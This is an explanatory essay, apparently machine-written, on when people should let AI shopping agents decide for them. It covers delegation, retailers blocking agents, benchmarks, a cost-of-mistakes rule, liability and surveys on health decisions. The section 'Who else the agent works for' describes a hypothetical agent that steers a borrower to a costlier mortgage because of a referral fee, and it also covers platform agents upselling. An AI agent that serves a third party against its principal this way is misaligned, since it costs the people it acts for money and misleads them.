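# Individual and collective choice when AI agents act for people

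## What does it mean for an AI agent to decide on someone's behalf?

A personal agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person, such as buying a coat or booking a flight. That person is its principal, the term lawyers and economists use for anyone who has someone else act for them. Earlier AI systems mostly produced text and pictures and left any action to the user. In January 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an agent called Operator (Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). It typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. By the end of 2026, Meta, Google and others had released their own purchasing agents.

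Most people would gladly hand their errands to an AI agent, but they would also be handing over some choices. Letting an agent pick the washing powder gives up very little. A course of medical treatment or a large loan can shape the rest of a person's life, and the choice of heating fuel affects neighbours who had no say in it. How much an agent should decide therefore depends partly on whose decision it was to begin with.

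### Advising, carrying out and deciding

Delegation here means giving an agent the power to choose and act. Asking for advice is not delegation, because the agent compares products and explains its ranking, but the person chooses and pays. An agent only carries out a decision when its instruction leaves nothing important open, such as an instruction to buy a particular kettle from a particular shop at or below a set price. If the instruction leaves open something the person would care about, the agent makes a decision. For example, "Find me a warm coat for under $200 and order it" leaves the agent to choose the cut, maker and seller.

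Kolt draws a related distinction between "copilots", language models that produce content on request, and "autopilots", agents that act towards a goal with little supervision. This separates advice from action, but how much an autopilot decides for itself depends on its instructions. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The user has not said which platforms the agent may use, when it must come back and ask, or whether it may pass part of the job to another agent. Unless someone has built in a rule, the agent will decide these things itself.

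No fixed boundary separates carrying out an instruction from making a decision. "Buy two litres of milk" is a complete instruction for most people, but for a shopper who refuses milk from certain farms, it leaves out the choice that matters most, which is where the milk comes from. An agent that doesn't know about the farms will make that choice without realizing it.

Decision authority is the right to settle a matter, and a person can keep it while the agent does all the work. In a house sale, for example, the estate agent advertises, shows buyers round and negotiates, but the owner accepts or refuses the offer. The equivalent for an AI agent is an approval checkpoint, where it must stop until its principal agrees. A checkpoint keeps authority with the person only if there is still something to decide when they reach it. Someone who taps "confirm" on a basket of forty items without reading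 it approves the purchase but decides almost nothing about what is in it.

The law on human agents starts from a similar idea. Kolt relies on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American common law published in 2006. It defines agency as arising when a principal agrees that an agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software can hardly consent, so the definition fits AI agents only loosely. The requirement of control fits better, since it means that a principal who delegates a task keeps the right to direct it. AI agents also raise the old difficulties of agency, since an agent often knows things its principal doesn't, has to use discretion, and may serve someone else's interests.

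### Where a decision can sit

A decision can sit with the agent, with the person, or with a group.

A principal can reasonably leave a decision to an agent when only the principal's preferences are at stake and the agent knows them well enough. A preference here is what a person would pick for themselves, given the options and their costs. Many preferences are settled and easy to state, such as wanting an aisle seat or unscented soap. Others don't exist until the person has thought about the matter, and until then the agent has nothing to follow. People also want to make some choices themselves, such as naming a child, even when an agent would choose well.

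A choice can have external effects, which are harms or benefits to people who did not make it. For example, smoke from a wood stove drifts into the house next door, and vaccinating a child protects classmates. Even an agent that follows its principal's wishes perfectly will ignore the harm to the neighbour if the principal does, because it acts only for the principal.

Groups can deal with such effects by collective choice, meaning a decision that a group makes through a shared procedure and that binds all its members, including those who opposed it. Examples include a vote in a residents' association and a national statute. Because it binds everyone, a collective choice differs from a total of private choices. If a thousand households each pick the stove they like best, the town ends up with a certain air quality that nobody chose. External effects are common, but most are too small to justify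 a rule.

### A household replaces its heating

Suppose a couple with two children own a small terraced house, and in October an engineer tells them that their gas boiler won't last the winter. They ask a personal agent to deal with it. They could fit another gas boiler or a heat pump, which uses electricity to move heat from the outside air to the radiators.

The agent goes through a year of energy bills, lists the certified installers in the area and asks them for quotes. It notices that the cheapest quote leaves out the removal of the old boiler. It compares the offers on the same terms, gets one installer to match another's price and finds a free day before the cold weather. Nobody in the house minds whether the work happens on a Tuesday, or which of two equally good firms does it. The agent can settle these things without asking, and repeated questions about them would annoy the household.

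The choice of system is harder. In this house the heat pump would cost more to install, and the couple would have to borrow. It would warm the rooms more slowly and evenly than the boiler did, and its outdoor unit would take up a corner of the yard where the children play. One of the couple works from home and is always cold, while the other grew up in a family with debts and hates owing money. The agent can calculate the monthly repayments exactly, but it can't look up how much worry about debt the couple would accept in exchange for comfort, because they won't know themselves until they have talked about it. They may also disagree, and then the agent's principal is a small group rather than one person.

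The state and the town had settled a third part of the purchase before the boiler failed. The state limits emissions from newly installed heating systems, and the town has added its own rule for streets with bad air. One boiler makes no measurable difference, but all the boilers together do, and a family that pays extra for cleaner heat gets hardly any of the benefit itself. One couple therefore can't decide how much all the households in the state may emit, let alone leave that decision to their agent. The limit binds the couple even if they voted for a party that opposed it, and the agent's job is to find out what it requires and book nothing that breaks it.

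These parts of the purchase affect one another. If the agent asks only gas engineers for quotes because the old system burned gas, the couple will never consider a heat pump. The agent will then have made the biggest decision in the purchase, though nobody asked it to and perhaps nobody noticed. A strict emission limit may rule out gas, leaving the couple to choose which heat pump to buy and how to pay for it. Without a limit, how much pollution the neighbours breathe depends on each household's separate choice, or on what its agent does by default.

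### Which agents are on offer, and which shops admit them

AI agents in 2026 mostly handle consumer goods and travel, so a heating system is an ambitious task for them. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*, a Swedish report that draws on CNBC, lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and Instinct among the companies whose agents can search, compare prices and complete a purchase. Meta introduced its agent, Muse, in September 2026. According to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, Muse also sends e-mails, books restaurants and connects directly to services such as Gmail and Ticketmaster.

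OpenAI has changed its approach to shopping more than once. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* reports that it dropped direct checkout inside ChatGPT in favour of apps run by retailers, and later launched agents called Dots that can shop. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that in the autumn OpenAI added a ChatGPT wallet for purchases through retailers' own checkouts.

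Many retailers also run their own assistants, such as Walmart's Sparky. A report by Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to merchants, distinguishes these from agents that can buy across many shops. According to The Paypers' summary, *Riskified report key takeaways*, the retailers' assistants guide customers but leave final approval of a purchase to the customer.

A shop can still block an agent that has its principal's permission. Amazon blocks most outside agents. It began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) quotes Amazon's stated reason, that outside applications should operate openly and respect a business's decision whether to take part. Amazon has also raised the safety of customers' credentials, a serious concern that banks share. But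 Amazon also has money at stake. Brands pay it to promote their products to people who browse, and agents don't browse in that way. Advertising brings in about a tenth of Amazon's net sales, according to a Reuters analysis in The Indian Express, *AI shopping agents could threaten Amazon and Walmart’s ad business*. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature purchases goods from other brands' websites, as Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026) points out, which seems somewhat inconsistent with its complaint about other companies' agents.

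Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025 over its shopping agent, Comet, and won a court order in March 2026. An appeals court overturned the order in August, and the case continues. Perplexity argues that its users authorised the agent. According to AI Central's *The Alexa Exception*, a commentator's newsletter, the appeals judges held that Amazon had not shown that the agent, rather than the user, accessed its systems. If that account is right, the judges had to consider who acts when software follows a person's order. Amazon may relent anyway. Just after the late-November sales, Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* mentioned reports that Amazon was considering readmitting Muse.

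Other retailers mostly draw the line somewhere between looking and buying:

- eBay forbids agents that place orders without human review. It told reporters that this is no blanket ban, although Muse had trouble even reading its listings by November, as The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026) relates.
- Gap and Coach let agents browse their catalogues but not complete a purchase, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?*
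- United Airlines prohibits outside agents from booking flights, and cites federal aviation and transport rules.
- Walmart opened a gateway for approved agents on 21 October. Customers can insist on approving each purchase or can cap the agent's spending, at $50, $100 or $200.
- The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) notes.

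In effect, these companies are writing rules about delegation. With human review at eBay, the agent proposes a choice and a person decides whether to accept it. A Walmart customer who sets a $50 cap lets the agent make only the small decisions. That is roughly what the couple with the boiler would want, though price is a crude measure of how much a decision matters to someone.

People who let an AI agent choose for them can still be responsible for what it does. Target's updated terms treat whatever an agent buys as authorised by the shopper, and Best Buy's make the customer responsible for an agent's activity. That responsibility includes the agent's mistakes, and in Visa's tests agents failed in about 43% of runs.

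Websites sometimes block AI agents by accident. Walmart told reporters that the human-verification checks that stopped Muse on its site were never meant to keep it out. Few large American retailers explicitly permit agents, but the number is growing. MEEDIA's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that, of 79 checked, one expressly admitted at least one AI agent in its public access file in 2024, six did in 2025 and sixteen did in 2026. The firm that did the counting sells advertising inside chatbots, so it has an interest in the trend.

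### How much agents buy

Published estimates of AI agents' share of online sales range from about 0.1% to 21% because they measure different things. Nearly all of them come from firms that sell to retailers.

The narrowest measure counts only sales that an agent completes from start to finish. EMARKETER, which sells forecasts to retailers and advertisers, expects these to total $1.44 billion in the United States in 2026, according to Digiday. It has separately forecast that AI platforms will account for $20.9 billion, or 1.5%, of American online retail sales. That implies total online sales of about $1.4 trillion, of which agent-completed sales would be about 0.1%. Bain & Company, a consultancy that advises retailers on this subject, has a worldwide estimate of the same order. It puts agent-led purchases at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value, according to NDTV Profit. If both of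 Bain's numbers are right, the average agent purchase is about half the size of an ordinary one.

The larger estimates of AI's share of shopping include purchases where AI only gave advice. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts "AI-driven commerce" at roughly 3% of American online sales this year. Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, expected AI and agents to "influence" 21% of worldwide online sales in the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the big discount days at the end of November. Its estimate rests partly on market assumptions, as IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) explains. The equivalent figure for the year before, in Salesforce's *AI and Agents Propel Cyber Week to Record $336.6B in Global Spend* (2025), covered customer-service chats and personalised product recommendations, and a shopper who chooses to buy a recommended product has not delegated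 anything to AI.

In Salesforce's own survey, about 31% of consumers had tried a personal agent, but only 8% had let AI buy something for them. Its analyst told KTVU, in *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, that people mainly use the tools to research products and find deals. The 8% is compatible with the tiny share of sales, since it includes shoppers who let AI buy something only once. Adobe, which sells software for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, found that clicks from AI tools to American shops rose 91% on Cyber Monday. But as Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) notes, Adobe gave no share of visits or revenue, so it is hard to tell how large this traffic is. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases closed on Amazon's own website, where most outside agents are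 not allowed to shop. People seem to take the AI's advice and then do the buying themselves.

Forecasts for 2030 need the same care. Bain expects agents to account for 15% to 25% of American online retail, but it counts every transaction that an agent initiates, influences or completes, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Morgan Stanley expects 10% to 20%. EMARKETER expects "AI-driven commerce" to reach 15% by then, but it expects purchases that agents complete from start to finish to grow by only about a tenth a year, to $1.76 billion in 2028. On that forecast, nearly all of the growth over the next two years will come from AI that helps people choose what to buy while they still place the order themselves.

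## When does it make sense to let an agent shop for you?

Shoppers who take an AI's advice but place the order themselves save less time than if an agent placed it, but they get to look at the product before paying. That look may be worth far more than the time it takes when they are buying a plane ticket, though it is hardly worth having for a bag of flour.

### A rule for a single purchase

Let *b* be the value of the effort an agent saves on each purchase, *p* the chance that it makes a wrong choice, and *L* the loss a wrong choice causes the person it shops for. Over many similar purchases, the average loss from wrong choices is *p* × *L* per purchase, so letting the agent buy without checking its choice makes sense when *b* is greater than *p* × *L*.

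A family that lets an agent buy its weekly groceries might save about half an hour a week, which it values at $8. If the agent buys something wrong one week in ten, such as a yoghurt that one of the children can't eat, and each mistake takes $15 worth of money and bother to fix, the expected loss is 0.1 × $15, or $1.50 a week. The family therefore gains $6.50 a week on average.

The same family then asks the agent to book a non-refundable flight. This saves them more effort, worth $20, but the agent again gets it wrong one time in ten, and a ticket for the wrong day wastes $400. The expected loss is now $40, so delegating without checking the agent's choice leaves the family $20 worse off on average.

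An approval checkpoint can make it worthwhile to let the agent book the flight. Suppose a parent checks the dates, airports and names before the agent pays. If this takes $2 worth of effort and catches 90% of the mistakes, it prevents $36 of the $40 expected loss. The family then gains $20 − $2 − $4 = $14. A checkpoint is worth adding whenever the loss it prevents is greater than the value of the effort it takes. For the groceries, the same $2 check would prevent only $1.35 of losses, so the family does better without it.

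| Purchase | *b* | *p* | *L* | Gain without a check | Gain with a $2 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly groceries | $8 | 0.1 | $15 | $6.50 | $5.85 |
| Non-refundable flight | $20 | 0.1 | $400 | −$20 | $14 |

The agent is equally reliable in both cases. Delegating the groceries would be worthwhile even if the agent made a mistake every second week, but letting it book flights unchecked is not worthwhile if more than one booking in twenty goes wrong.

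*L* depends heavily on whether a mistake can be undone. A shopper can mail back an unwanted $400 coat if the shop accepts returns, but a $30 train ticket for the wrong morning can make someone miss a job interview. If the airline allowed free cancellation for a day, and the family read the confirmation e-mail, a wrong booking might cost them $10 in inconvenience. Unchecked delegation would then gain $19. In PYMNTS's *Visa Says AI Can Shop* (2026), Visa executive Andrew Torre similarly argues that shoppers' confidence in agents will depend on clear authorisation and on being able to reverse a purchase.

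People make mistakes too, so the rule should count only the agent's extra ones. Someone who books the wrong flight one time in twenty already loses an average of $20 per booking. The agent's extra mistakes cost that person another $20, which equals the value of the effort it saves. The rule also relies on averages, which are a better guide to a weekly shop than to a rare disaster. A family that could not pay the rent after losing $400 has good reason to check the agent's choices even when delegating is better on average.

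For the flight, delegating beats booking by hand only if a check that costs $2 catches more than 55% of the mistakes. A tired parent who taps "confirm" on the way to work may well catch fewer.

### What people want an agent for

*The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes the demand for AI agents as derived demand, meaning that people want an agent only because it helps them get something else, such as a good gas grill. The title refers to Ronald Coase, an economist who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets, such as finding prices and negotiating terms, shape how people organise business. Agents could make many of those costs very small.

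The economists expect people to use agents either to make better decisions than they would alone, or to make decisions of similar or even lower quality with much less effort. The grocery example is the second kind, since the family accepts $1.50 of mistakes to save $8 of work. When an agent improves the decision, *b* has to include the improvement. For example, an agent that collects quotes from thirty insurers might find a policy $200 cheaper than the one its principal would have renewed without thinking. This saves the principal no work, because they would never have asked for thirty quotes. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that tasks like this, which nobody would otherwise attempt, may matter more than the time saved on familiar ones.

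They also predict that agents will catch on first in high-stakes markets such as housing and jobs, where people already hire human agents. This fits the rule even though a mistake over a house is very expensive, because buying one also takes a lot of effort, and someone who does it once a decade may make more mistakes alone than with a well-informed agent. Estate agents also leave the final decision to their clients, so their success is evidence for delegation only when the client still approves the final choice.

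### What the shopper leaves unsaid

An agent can also go wrong because the person using it never told it what mattered to them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to writing a contract. Just as no contract covers everything that might happen, nobody can specify what they would choose from every possible set of options. Some gap between what a person wants and what their agent buys is therefore inevitable, even if the agent follows its instructions exactly.

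Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between what people leave unsaid and an agent's failure to understand what they did say. They add that some transactions leave much more unsaid than others. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, which they can explain to an agent in a sentence. A buyer may care about the commute, the school, the age of the roof and the light in the kitchen. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population for a good match for the people they represent. Small errors can add up so badly that, when enough characteristics matter, people would do better to meet just two candidates themselves.

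When a shopper's instructions don't settle a choice, the agent relies on a preference of its own or a guess about the average customer. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* gave three of Anthropic's Claude models the same list of 20 coffees and asked each model 50 times to buy "coffee beans". Two of the models favoured the dark roast with the most reviews. The third, Opus 5, picked a medium roast 48 times, on the grounds that it was the safest choice for someone with no stated preferences. The test left out the instructions that a shopping company would add, so a real agent might choose differently. It would still have to choose on some basis, and the shopper may never learn what the other options were.

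One bag of the wrong coffee hardly matters, but Hadfield and Koh point out that agents' mistakes can distort prices when many people delegate. Prices normally reflect what people want, and they still do if the mistakes are random and independent, because these cancel out across a large market. But if millions of agents run on a model that favours medium roast, their mistakes won't cancel out, and roasters will overestimate how much their customers want it. The effect on shoppers isn't always bad. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

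An agent can learn more about what its principal wants by asking questions, but each question takes some of the effort the agent was supposed to save. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents must therefore learn when to act and when to defer to their principal. They also hope that agents will help people discover what they want. A house-hunting agent might notice that its principal keeps choosing places with large windows near parks, and ask about it.

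A checkpoint can be worthwhile even on cheap purchases if the agent chooses well when to ask. Suppose the grocery agent asks for approval only in the one week out of five when it is least sure, and 80% of its mistakes fall in those weeks. The checks then cost an average of $0.40 a week and prevent $1.08 of losses, which raises the family's gain from $6.50 to $7.18. This works only if the agent can recognize when it is likely to make a mistake.

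### How well agents buy

Tests give some idea of what *p* might be in practice. The failure rate of about 43% comes from a benchmark that Visa (2026) released on 5 November. In it, 22 AI models from 12 developers each attempted 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop, three times, for 990 runs in all. The customer was another AI agent with a list of needs, only some of which it volunteered. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) gives an example in which the television had to work with a child's games console and come with a 30-day return window. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then buy something suitable, or buy nothing if nothing fitted.

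The 43% failure rate is too high to use as *p*, because in nearly half of the failed runs the model bought nothing, which wastes the customer's time but not their money. The other 54% of failed runs ended in a purchase, and they make up about 23% of all runs. Some of those purchases may have been suitable, since a model also failed if it bought before asking enough questions, so the models made a wrong purchase in at most 23% of runs. With *p* at 23%, the invented family would still gain $4.55 on its groceries and $8.80 on a checked flight, but it would lose $72 on an unchecked one.

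Asking questions made a clear difference. The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Paying more also helped. The five most expensive models passed 67.1%, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. The best models, from Google and Meta, passed 82.2%.

Models were inconsistent, passing all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. This implies that about four in ten successful attempts came from a model that failed the same task at least once. So someone whose agent chose a good laptop last month has less reason to trust it with the next one than they might think.

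Visa sells services that support payments by agents, so it gains if people conclude that agents need more safeguards. Its test also covers only the choice of product, but an agent making a real purchase can also make mistakes with the delivery address and the payment. The simulated customer had exact requirements, which real customers often lack.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle with one another over 50 real products, including cars and homes. The buyer's agent had a budget and an instruction to pay as little as possible, while the seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale cost. Stronger models got better deals, but the choice of model mattered much more for sellers. Changing the buyer's model against a seller using GPT-3.5, the weakest model, shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing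 the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer shifted it by up to 14.9 points. If that pattern holds in real shops, a customer who pays for a better agent may gain less than a shop that does the same.

Some buyer agents exceeded their budgets, and some offered more than the retail price. Agents with generous budgets also settled too readily, although they had the same instructions as the others. A spending cap limits the worst loss, but a cap set far above the price may encourage an agent to pay more when it haggles. The models behind these agents are now old, and today's models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a gap between strong and weak models can persist even as all of them improve.

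Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found such a gap among real people trading their own belongings. In December 2025, the AI company gave 69 employees $100 each, and its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week without asking anyone for approval. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. They were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

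Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Among items that sold more than once, Opus got sellers $2.68 more on average than Haiku did for the same item, and saved buyers $2.45. The average item sold for about $20, so the weaker model cost people roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to haggle hard made no clear difference.

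The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for the deals that Opus made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Some may have just liked the goods better, because the markets produced different bundles. The trial was small, the participants were willing colleagues, and Anthropic sells the more expensive model that won. Still, the result suggests that checkpoints won't reliably protect people from a weaker agent. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which he would have stopped if he had seen the purchase first, but he would have had no way to see that a better agent could have got a jacket for $2.45 less.

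### Who else the agent works for

An agent can make a bad choice by mistake, or because someone else profits from it. In a hypothetical case from the National Law Review, a consumer asks an agent for the best available mortgage. The agent applies to a lender with a higher rate because that lender pays the agent's platform a referral fee. On a $300,000 loan, an extra half a percentage point costs about $1,500 in the first year. The borrower sees a plausible offer from a real bank and approves it, so the approval step doesn't prevent the bad choice.

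Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring with them from agents that a platform provides, which they call "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes bowling alleys lend out. Walmart's Sparky is one example. A platform's agent is easy to use and knows the shop's stock well, but it may steer customers towards products the platform prefers or ignore better ones elsewhere. One of the five authors works for Amazon, which makes their frankness about steering more notable. A customer's own agent can compare shops, but only those that let it in, and Amazon has blocked Muse.

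Bringing your own agent doesn't remove the conflict either. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some agents will be free and funded by advertising, as search engines are. Their providers would then serve both users and advertisers, but only the advertisers would pay them.

But an agent could also protect the person it shops for from much of the manipulation that already exists. Many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call, and phone companies profit from it. Shahidi and colleagues expect a capable agent to work out the cheapest contract and ignore empty advertising, but they also expect sellers to design their pages to influence agents. Sellers might try to raise their review counts, for example, since two of the three models in the coffee test favoured the product with the most reviews.

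The law professors Bartholomew and Becher believe that steering shoppers is already part of the business. They note that Salesforce advertises agents that can "effortlessly upsell", which is hard to read as anything but steering, since upselling means getting customers to spend more. Mastercard reports that its assistant, Shopping Muse (unrelated to Meta's agent), turns 15% to 20% more visitors into buyers than ordinary search does. This is weaker evidence, because a tool that helped people find what they were looking for would also increase sales.

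Human agents have long faced the same temptation. In American law, an agent owes its principal a duty of loyalty, so it must act for the principal's benefit and not take secret payments from the other side. Software can't owe a duty, so lawmakers would have to place it on the company that provides the agent. A mortgage platform with such a duty would have to refuse the referral fee, or disclose it and get the borrower's consent. According to the National Law Review, Bartholomew proposes rules against self-dealing, independent audits, and "algorithmic nutrition labels" that tell consumers how an agent makes its choices. Audits seem especially useful because an auditor can compare thousands of recommendations and find a bias that no single borrower could see.

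### Who pays for a mistake

The rule treats *L* as the principal's loss, but a refund can shift that loss to the shop, the bank or the agent's provider. Roberts reports that it is still unclear who should be liable when an agent makes a rogue purchase. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), 28% of consumers wanted liability to be clearly assigned, and 44% of merchants wanted strong protection against unauthorised transactions.

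Visa says its existing rules already apply. Irene Auma, its head of risk for Southern and East Africa, told reporters that the consumer remains the party who originates a payment, even if an agent initiates it. Visa decides liability for fraud case by case after an investigation, according to TechCentral's *Visa lays groundwork for AI payments in South Africa*. This works reasonably well when a thief hijacks an agent, but it offers much less to someone whose agent booked the wrong week, because that payment wasn't fraud and, under terms like Target's, the shopper authorised it.

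Who should fairly pay for an agent's mistake depends on how it happened. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight to Lisbon on Friday the 12th and the agent books the 19th. The provider should pay, because it built the agent and only it can make the agent more accurate. If the traveller typed the 19th by accident, the provider did nothing wrong. If the traveller wrote "next Friday", which people use for both dates, either side could have prevented the loss with one question. Always charging the traveller would give the provider little reason to improve its agent, while always charging the provider would give travellers little reason to check their bookings.

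Nobody can tell these cases apart without a record of what the traveller said and approved, and payment companies have begun to build part of one. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol verifies that a recognised agent is acting on a consumer's genuine instruction. Rzeczpospolita's *AI zrobi zakupy za Polaków* describes a Polish pilot with real shops, where an agent chose products within the cardholder's limits, but the cardholder had to authorise every purchase and did so with biometrics.

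A fingerprint proves that someone approved a payment, but not whether they saw the right date or whether the agent had left out a cheaper flight. Settling the Lisbon dispute would require a record of the original request and the screen the traveller approved. Exposing the mortgage fee would also require a record of the offers the agent considered and any payments its provider received. Records this detailed would reveal a lot about the principal's life, which is a good reason to let the principal keep them and to limit who else can read them.

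### What shopping is good for

Bartholomew and Becher argue in "The End of Shopping", forthcoming in the *William & Mary Law Review*, that shopping is more than a chore. It has economic, psychological and cultural value that people overlook, they argue, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*. They accept that agents could make consumers more satisfied and markets more competitive, but they worry as much about agents that work well as about agents that fail.

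In their shorter articles, Bartholomew and Becher name several things that shoppers could lose by using an agent. One is the pleasure of looking forward to a purchase. Another is a sense of authorship, because people express their judgement and ethics in what they buy, and the things they choose help make them who they are. Shopping also trains people to evaluate and compare, and *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* argues that these habits spread through the rest of society.

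The rule can account for the pleasure of shopping. If somebody enjoys an hour at the market and would pay $10 not to lose it, that $10 is subtracted from *b*, and the groceries are no longer worth delegating. The same person may be glad never to compare car insurance again. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, notes that Americans spend more time shopping than on education or volunteering. He uses this to show how much shopping matters to people, but it also shows how much time an agent could free for other things. As long as people can choose which purchases to hand over, they can keep the ones they enjoy.

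How far a purchase remains a person's own choice depends on what they delegate. A person who tells an agent to buy only fair-trade coffee has still made the ethical choice, and may keep to it more reliably than they would in a hurry at the supermarket. But someone who has never thought about where coffee comes from might start to wonder while standing at the shelf, and an agent that reorders the usual brand without asking removes that chance.

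The evidence that people suffer from losing control is weaker. Bartholomew and Becher cite an experiment in which people planning a trip deliberately picked options that went against their stated preferences after hearing that their choices were predictable. This shows that people will accept a worse trip to avoid feeling predictable, but not that they benefit from shopping for themselves. They may also get used to agents, as they did to satellite navigation.

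The loss of practice is the hardest part of the argument to dismiss, because people may not notice it and so can't weigh it when they delegate. It would also make them worse at checking the agent's choices, which the rule depends on. A parent who has booked many flights knows to look for a change of airports mid-journey, but one whose agent has always done the booking may not. If checks on the $400 flight caught only half of the mistakes instead of 90%, the family's $14 gain would become a $2 loss. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who use shopping agents get worse at checking them.

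Most of the remedies Bartholomew proposes deal with conflicts of interest, but even a loyal agent would take away the anticipation and practice people get from shopping for themselves. Only his call for meaningful consumer control, including an "off" switch, addresses that loss directly. A separate switch for each kind of purchase would be more useful than a single one, because people could leave washing powder to the agent and still choose their own books.

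## Which personal decisions should people keep, especially about health?

Books and washing powder are easy cases because a bad choice does little harm. People also make decisions about their health, their savings and the people close to them, and the effects of some mistakes there last for years. AI agents can now do much of the work behind these decisions too.

### What people say they would hand over

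In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (the entire task).

| Area of life | Average amount people would hand over (0–4) |
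|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

People were more cautious about physical health than about travel, but by less than half a point, and they were about as cautious about physical health as about work. The difference from travel was much larger for mental health. People wanted AI to do nothing at all in 31.8% of answers about mental health, compared with 10.4% for travel. Each average combines easy and hard tasks, and fewer than 60 people on average rated each task, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular medical decision.

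Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to hand over. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 0.47 points more delegation. People also wanted to hand over more if they were happy for the AI to take the lead, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money. They wanted to hand over slightly less if they worried that their life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Privacy worries made no clear difference once Wheeler and colleagues had accounted for the other answers. A survey like this can't show the direction of cause and effect, since wanting to get rid of a chore may lead people to trust the agent.

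Respondents also rated how much each task affected the well-being of people they cared about, but these ratings did not independently predict their answers. The estimate was close to zero and fairly precise, so a large direct effect is unlikely. Concern for others could still affect answers indirectly by reducing trust, because someone who fears an agent will upset their mother may trust it less. The question also did not cover effects on strangers.

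Wheeler and colleagues asked people how they would want the AI to do the task. In about two-thirds of the answers, people wanted help or suggestions, and in 48% they wanted the AI to carry the task out. About a quarter of the answers included both. One person wanted an agent to act by itself but to let them "approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy", although people explicitly requested a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the answers. Perhaps the others took that right for granted.

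All these answers were about imaginary agents, and people may feel differently after a real one makes a mistake, such as cancelling the wrong appointment. The general public may well want to keep more decisions than the participants did, because the participants were unusually comfortable with AI. All of them had used it, 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and 62% had a positive view of it.

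*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than a thousand people across several continents, found a much stronger wish to stay in charge. Around eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters, such as money and medical care, even if this made the agents slower. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since the project asked people directly about permission, while Wheeler and colleagues counted those who raised it themselves. The project published its early findings without explaining how it chose the participants.

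### Why wanting to keep a decision isn't enough

If someone wants to make a decision about their own life, other people have a good reason to let them. But wanting to make the decision doesn't show that it's wise to do so. A man might insist on doing his own taxes because he distrusts software, and overpay every year. He might also let an agent answer a letter from a brother he has fallen out with, and later wish he had written the reply himself.

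People's wishes about what to delegate can also change with habit. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of it. If using AI causes that preference, a survey in five years could find people wanting to keep far fewer decisions, even though those decisions would still matter just as much.

In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2014) argues that people often prefer to leave health and retirement plans to an institution they trust, because they lack time and information and know they have biases. Making them choose anyway is then paternalistic, even when the aim is to respect their freedom. Sunstein would settle most cases by comparing the burden of making a decision with the harm of getting it wrong, much as the rule for purchases does. In Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default*, he adds that forced choices use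 up people's limited attention, which itself intrudes on their autonomy.

If Sunstein is right, people need a better reason to keep a decision than the general value of choosing.

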